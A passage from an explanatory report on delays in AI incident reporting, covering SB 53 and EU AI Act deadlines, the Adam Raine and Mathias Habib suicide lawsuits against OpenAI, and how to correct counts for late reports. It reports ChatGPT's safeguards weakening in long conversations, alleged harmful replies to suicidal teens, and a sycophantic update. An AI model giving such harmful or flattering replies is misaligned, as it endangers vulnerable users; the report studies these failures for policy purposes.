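SB 53 requires only a short report, but its reporting threshold is too high to make short reports worthwhile. It also lets the developer decide whether to amend its first report, and doesn't expressly give Cal OES the power to demand more information. A system of short reports needs an authority with that power and enough staff to use it, and it needs companies to keep their records until the authority can follow up.

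## Time from the first failure to a report

Even when a duty to report has a sensible threshold, the report can arrive long after the failure began. The table divides the delay into five stages, with invented figures for the medical assistant that stops accounting for a patient's kidney disease after about 40 messages.

| Stage | Ends when | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First failure to first notice | A doctor or pharmacist notices a wrong dose | 60 days |
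| Notice to report | Someone at the developer receives a complaint | 30 days |
| Report to recognition of a pattern | The developer connects the complaints | 40 days |
| Recognition to legal filing | The developer reports to an authority | 15 days |
| Filing to public knowledge | Other hospitals and patients find out | Up to a year, or never |

The first three stages make up the detection delay, which is 130 days here, and the authority learns of the failure on day 145. If the law cut the filing limit from 15 days to two, as the November report to California's governor proposes, the authority would learn of it on day 132, only 9% sooner. Halving the time it takes to connect the complaints would save 20 days.

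The cost of delay is easy to estimate if the failure rate is steady:

failures before a fix = daily rate × delay.

If a fault causes 100 failures a day and the developer fixes it on the day it recognises the pattern, 130 days after the first failure, about 13,000 failures (100 × 130) have already happened. Each day cut from any of the first three stages prevents 100 failures. Filing the report faster prevents none of them, though it may help if the authority warns other companies or forces a reluctant one to act. If the rate instead grows steadily from zero to 100 a day, the total is about 6,500, but 100 of them still happen on the last day.

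Some failures skip stages. Automated monitoring can make the first two unnecessary, and a single death may be enough to start an investigation even if no pattern has emerged.

### What starts a legal clock

Legal deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long the first three stages take. SB 53, as published on CounselStack, gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. A Mondaq checklist for company lawyers notes that the law doesn't define "discover" and advises companies to define it themselves. Each company can therefore set its own rule for when the 15 days begin.

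Suppose software flags a suspicious conversation on day 1, a support agent reads a complaint about it on day 10, an engineer confirms the failure on day 40, and a lawyer concludes on day 55 that it meets the legal definition. The report could be due on day 16, 25, 55 or 70, depending on which event counts as discovery. The law refers to discovering a critical safety incident, so a company can plausibly argue for day 70 on the grounds that it hadn't discovered one until it knew the event qualified.

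The EU AI Act has a similar problem, because the 15-day reporting limit for high-risk systems in Article 73(2) runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. Suppose a hospital learns of an injury on 1 March and tells the provider on 20 March. If the hospital's awareness counts, the provider's deadline was 16 March, four days before it heard about the injury.

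EU cybersecurity law is clearer about when a manufacturer counts as aware of a problem. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes July 2026 guidance that treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The manufacturer then has 24 hours to send an early warning. The standard is usable, but a slow initial assessment still postpones the deadline.

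A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can also reward companies for not looking for failures. Suppose two developers have the same reportable failure and must report it within 15 days of finding it. One searches its logs every day and finds the failure on day 5, so it must report by day 20. The other waits for complaints and finds it on day 130, so it has until day 145. Both can meet the deadline, but the company that searched its logs faces questions from the authorities about four months earlier.

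Legislators could count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have known about the failure. That would remove some of the reward for not finding out, but companies and regulators would argue over what "reasonably careful" means. The US rule for car crashes avoids this dispute by counting even an unverified complaint as notice. A chatbot developer that receives hundreds of complaints a day couldn't investigate each one by a deadline, so a similar rule for chatbots would have to cover only complaints that allege severe harm, such as a death or hospital stay.

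The last stage, sharing what was reported, also has no firm time limit. In California, an incident that officials review just after one annual summary can't appear until the next, about a year later. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no mandate to share its serious-incident reports publicly. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers to inform affected users.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

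ChatGPT's safeguards on suicide are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. OpenAI publicly acknowledged this on 26 August 2025, the day a bereaved family sued the company.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his parents, alleges that he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by late autumn. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

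If this is accurate, the software detected signs of danger about four months before he died. But a flag completes only the first stage if no employee reads it. The lawyers say that 23 of the flags, or 6%, had a confidence above 90%, so alerting staff to only those would have given them 23 chances to look. They also say the software gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%, although the earlier conversations made its meaning clear.

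The teenager's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his devices after his death. They sued 137 days after he died. *The New York Times* was the first to report the case, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", without giving a date. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI learned of the problem either in testing before it launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 or in the following months, and that it hid the problem. If the weakness was there at launch, 470 days passed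 before OpenAI described it publicly.

OpenAI had evidence of a problem from its own tests at least 19 days before its public explanation. The lawyers cite a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a test of requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but 73.5% when each was a conversation with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally relied on single-message tests. The second test may also have contained harder requests, so conversation length may not explain all of the difference.

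OpenAI denies liability for Adam Raine's death and blames "misuse" and unintended use of ChatGPT in a court filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company submitted the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

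These arguments are about what caused one death. They don't contradict OpenAI's general statement that its safeguards can weaken, and a chatbot can give a hundred good answers and still give a dangerous one later in the same conversation.

### The safeguards and lawsuits that followed

A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. It introduced parental controls later that month and an updated default model on 3 October. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations.

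OpenAI was still working on the problem in February 2026, developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). In May it announced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that these and related updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If this means that the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67% beforehand, so these tests must have been harder than the ones behind the 95% figure. Neither result measures the failure rate in ordinary use.

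More families had sued by then. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a motion from 14 November 2025 that covered eight cases, five of them over deaths. In February 2026, a California court ordered 12 cases to be coordinated. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), basic questions remained open in May, including whether a chatbot is legally a product.

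Florida became the first of nine states to sue over similar concerns. Its attorney general announced the suit on 1 June 2026, 416 days after Raine's death. The complaint uses Raine's case as an example (LBC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*). It also cites researchers who posed as a teenager and reportedly received harmful advice (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'*). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for minors. On 28 September, Florida asked a court to restrict ChatGPT immediately (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

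Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states accuse the company of presenting harmful products as safe, and whistleblowers had indicated that it should have known of the dangers. The eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the lawsuits aren't eight independent discoveries of the same failure.

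Another family sued on the same day. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Habib died by suicide on 22 April 2026, after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT that his parents say became harmful. They allege that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. They sued 175 days after he died. If the allegations are true, a similar failure occurred after OpenAI had introduced several of its new safeguards.

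The table shows how the main facts and allegations reached the public.

| What became public | When | Channel | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's lower score in longer tests | 7 August 2025 | OpenAI's own testing | OpenAI's result, as the family's lawyers describe it |
| Raine's conversations | 26 August 2025 | His parents' search, a lawsuit and the press | Real chats, but OpenAI says the selected portions need more context |
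| Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | 26 August 2025 | OpenAI's website | Company's acknowledgement |
| More than 100 referrals to help | 25 November 2025 | OpenAI's court filing | Company's claim |
| OpenAI misled the public about safety | June and October 2026 | State lawsuits, drawing on earlier cases, outside tests and whistleblowers | Allegation |
| Habib's conversations | October 2026 | His parents' lawsuit | Allegation |

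None of these facts came from a feedback button or a mandatory incident report. SB 53 wasn't in force when Raine died, and his death probably wouldn't have met its definition of a reportable incident anyway. The lawsuits revealed far more than a short official form would have, but only after someone had died and a family had found the conversations and hired lawyers.

### Correcting for reports that haven't arrived

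Because reports arrive late, the most recent weeks always look safer than they were. Analysts can partly correct for this if they sort reports by when the failure happened, and if they know how quickly reports normally arrive:

estimated final number = reports so far / share that normally arrives by now.

Suppose 40 reports have arrived about failures in one week. Records for much older weeks show that 25% of reports normally arrive by this point, so the estimated total for the week is 40 / 0.25 = 160. If a typical week ends up with 120 reports, failures would appear to have fallen by two-thirds based on the raw count, but to have risen by a third after the correction.

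The estimate of 160 reports is rough. Under the Poisson assumption used earlier, chance alone gives a range of about 110 to 210. The 25% share may also be wrong, and if the true share is 20%, the estimate rises to 200. If no reports have arrived yet, the formula gives zero for any share. The formula also estimates only the reports that will eventually arrive, so if users report 6% of failures, 160 reports correspond to about 2,700 failures.

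The correction fails when people start reporting at a different speed. After a news story, users may recognise the problem and report it sooner, so that half of the reports have arrived by now instead of a quarter. The final total implied by the 40 reports is then 80, but the formula still assumes a quarter and estimates 160. Publicity can also bring in reports about much older failures and reports from people who would otherwise never have made one. The number of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health rose from one in August 2025 to at least eight in November, but this doesn't mean that harm increased eightfold in 80 days, because sorting the cases by filing date makes older harm look new.

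A model update can cause the opposite error. If the old model's failures were obvious and the new one's are subtle, users may take longer to notice them. If only 10% of the eventual reports have arrived, 40 reports so far imply a total of 400, and the formula's estimate is less than half of that. A new complaint form or a change in the mix of users can also make past delays a poor guide to current ones.

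Records of past delays are incomplete for a young product. A chatbot that has been available for three months can't yet have a report that took 137 days, so its developer will overestimate the share of reports that has already arrived. The developer can check the formula by applying it to an old week, using only the reports that had arrived at the time, and comparing the estimate with the final count.

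### Reporting delays and the life of a model

Measured delays for AI range from days to months. OpenAI recognised its sycophantic update within three days, Anthropic fixed its first routing bug after 30 days, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach 12 days after the intrusion began. The two deaths took 137 and 175 days to reach a court. The typical delay is probably longer, because these are well-known cases and nobody can measure the delay for a failure that is still undiscovered.

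Vaccine safety offers a rough comparison. When Dai and colleagues replayed the American myocarditis reports, their betting test flagged young men on 23 March 2021, about 14 weeks after the first vaccinations. That delay reflects how quickly evidence accumulated under one method and doesn't show when officials acted. Most young men also weren't eligible for a vaccine at first. The five-day limit for reporting serious vehicle crashes is a legal deadline, so it doesn't measure the full delay either.

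Public AI databases can't list an incident before their sources report it. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage, so it could hardly have listed Raine's death before the press reported the lawsuit in August 2025. Anyone who counted such deaths in the database that July would have missed it. Some entries also have no clear date for the first failure. Of the 12 entries that Mengesha and colleagues matched to chatbots and self-harm in 2025, three were safety tests and three were composite accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

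Developers often replace models faster than this. In an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compares the default model of 15 August 2025 with the version that replaced it on 3 October, 49 days later. At that pace, a report that takes 137 days would arrive when the model that failed was almost three versions old. DeepSeek made ten releases under one name in 19 months, about one every two months. GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, was no longer ChatGPT's default when Raine's parents sued.

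An engineer who tests such a complaint on the current model may find nothing wrong and close the case. The fault may be gone, or it may now appear only in a slightly different conversation. A late report is still useful as a test for later models, and OpenAI based its October 2025 test of long conversations on real-world scenarios. But this requires that someone kept the conversation, and a log kept for 30 days would be deleted long before day 137.
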